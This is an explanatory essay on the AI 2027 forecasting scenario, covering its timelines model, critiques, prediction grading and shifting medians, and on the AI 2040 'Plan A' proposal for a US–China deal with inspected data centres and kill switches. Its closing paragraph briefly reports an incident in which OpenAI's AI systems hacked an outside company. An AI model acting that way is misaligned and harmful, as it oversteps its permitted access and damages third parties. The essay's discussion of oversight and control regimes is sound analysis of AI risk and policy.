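Many readers took AI 2027 as a claim that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, or mode. The mode can differ from the median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that something will have happened.

The most likely year and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 25%. The cumulative chance first passes 50% in 2029, which is the median. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because there is a limit to how early something can arrive but almost no limit to how late.

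Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Alexander disclosed this at publication in *Introducing AI 2027*, and said that his own median and those of other authors were later still. He suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. The team left the date alone partly because it would have been annoying to change. In November 2025, more than seven months after publishing the scenario with 2027 in its title, they added a note about the difference to its opening page.

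### The dispute over the timelines model

The team published research supplements and computer simulations alongside the story AI 2027. In 2025 a blogger called titotal examined the timelines model in detail and argued that it was much less rigorous than it looked. The criticism mattered because the modelling was part of the reason people treated the story as more than fiction.

One of titotal's main objections was to how the model extended a trend in "time horizons". METR, the testing organisation that Mowshowitz also lists, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. The team gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. An infinite number of such doublings takes only 50 months (5 divided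 by 0.1). The curve therefore reaches infinity on a fixed date, and starting from much less capable AI delays that date surprisingly little. titotal argued that much of what readers would attribute to data came from the assumed shape of the curve.

Lifland replied publicly, and the team corrected some errors but still considered short timelines plausible. Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that a graph they had shared contained an error, which made the predicted growth in time horizons look faster than in a typical run of their model. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team described reliance on time horizons as having "huge weaknesses". One, close to titotal's objection, was that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

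The group had replaced the original model by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 the team added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the team subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder keeps doubling. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. The method avoids having to guess what task length amounts to full automation, but it depends on estimates of uplift, which often come from the engineers themselves.

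### How the predictions have held up

AI 2027 included enough numerical predictions for the team to grade them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, raised the figure to about 75%.

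Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation months later than predicted. The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents for personal tasks would struggle to catch on.

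Self-grading leaves room for generosity, especially on predictions in words. For the numerical predictions, though, the team chose an unflattering summary, a pace of 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, or 84% using the median, but the team rejected both as worse measures. A pace of 65% is a clear miss if the scenario was a timetable, but a respectable result for a story that its authors expected to move somewhat faster than reality.

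Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the 2025 dates in the table below, and the group's later updates give the rest. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. An AI is an "automated coder" if a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. An AI is a "superhuman AI researcher" if the company would sooner lose all its human researchers than work with the world's best researchers and no AI.

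| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Newspapers reported the move to later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted autonomous coding in 2027 with a new estimate of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). This comparison exaggerated a real delay by setting the scenario's most likely year against a later median. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was still 2029.

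In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than expected. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length needed for full automation from three years to one.

A larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. The forecasters' medians for a superhuman AI researcher now fell between May and November 2027, assuming no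 substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The team used several other methods to check the new forecast, and most pointed to 2027, although one based on engineers' reported uplift gave mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on recent data from Anthropic. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

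Mowshowitz (2026) did not fully accept the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also complained that many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since the leading companies had already described how fast they were moving.

The evidence supports the group's broad claim better than its specific dates. The group took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research in the late 2020s and described the process in detail, and by late 2026 that possibility was much harder to dismiss. But its model's central estimates were first too early and then, based on METR's evidence, too late. The group published its revisions, which makes these errors unusually easy to see.

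### AI 2040: Plan A

The second big scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said that it had taken most of the team's time for the past year. Larsen led the project, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, joined Dean, Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo as an author.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. The authors assume that governments follow their advice, then try to predict the consequences. They call this "scenario scrutiny" and argue that most AI policy proposals no longer seem workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. *Introducing Plan A*, on Alexander's blog, also presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's vision for AI is at least as good.

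In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would arrive, that delays superintelligence until 2040. Progress continues during the 2030s under tight control. By 2035, AIs match top human professionals in nearly every field, and the economy grows so fast that countries agree to limit growth, for example to one doubling a year.

Kokotajlo explained the main measures to Lawfare. All new AI research and training would take place in data centres with inspectors from several countries, and everything done there would be public. Separate data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are now. Engineers would limit the connections between chips in these centres so that the centres would be very inefficient for training new models. Openness would let outsiders check whether developers follow safety rules,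 and would help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government controlled the most powerful AI.

The last main measure is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side could disable the other's new data centres through built-in kill switches. As a crude backup, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

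### The "dry tinder" objection

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that the plan could make a failure much more dangerous. He compares it to halting a fire at the city gates while filling the city with flammable buildings. The deal holds back improvements in AI software but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, far more computing power would be available for an intelligence explosion.

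How much faster the explosion would be depends on how much research speeds up with more chips. Davidson says the team estimates that ten times the computing power would make it about five times as fast. Kokotajlo used a factor of about three on the podcast. The table applies both factors to an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year.

| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power | Duration with a factor of five | Duration with a factor of three |
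|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About 4.5 days |

These durations may be too short, since some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. Even so, governments would have much less time to react than if they had never made the deal.

The team's answer is to destroy the new data centres, which would return the world to roughly the computing power it had when the deal began. Davidson, who had raised the problem when commenting on a draft, doubts that this would work. A country might hide a violation for the few days it needed, or defend its data centres long enough to finish. His greatest concern is that the other side would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages countries from attacking. This plan depends on a country being willing to destroy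 its rival's data centres, and the same fear would discourage it from doing so. To stop the rival from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, and the rival's response would do enormous damage to the attacker's own economy.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the measure is a fail-safe that makes the plan less risky but isn't essential to it. He argued that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres even without kill switches, and that the switches would give them a less dangerous way to disable the centres. This is a reasonable answer if leaders are convinced that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, but it does not help much if they are unsure, and Davidson argues that political conviction could fade over a decade.

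Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A as a whole. He leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if that proved unsafe but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that AI improved through software may be harder to understand and control than AI improved by adding computing power.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objected that the agreement contains no procedures for making decisions. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to include, and that transparency and destructible data centres would be a significant improvement even if countries had to settle everything else case by case. That is an argument that the plan is better than nothing, but it leaves open who would decide when an AI was safe enough to build.

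Kokotajlo has conceded a different weakness, that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. By mid-August the team had published a separate post on domestic regulation.

It is too early to find much effect on policy. After the scenario came out, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging but did not claim credit. By August he had raised his estimate of the chance that the United States would follow something like Plan A from 15% to 18%, after an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems hacked an outside company.
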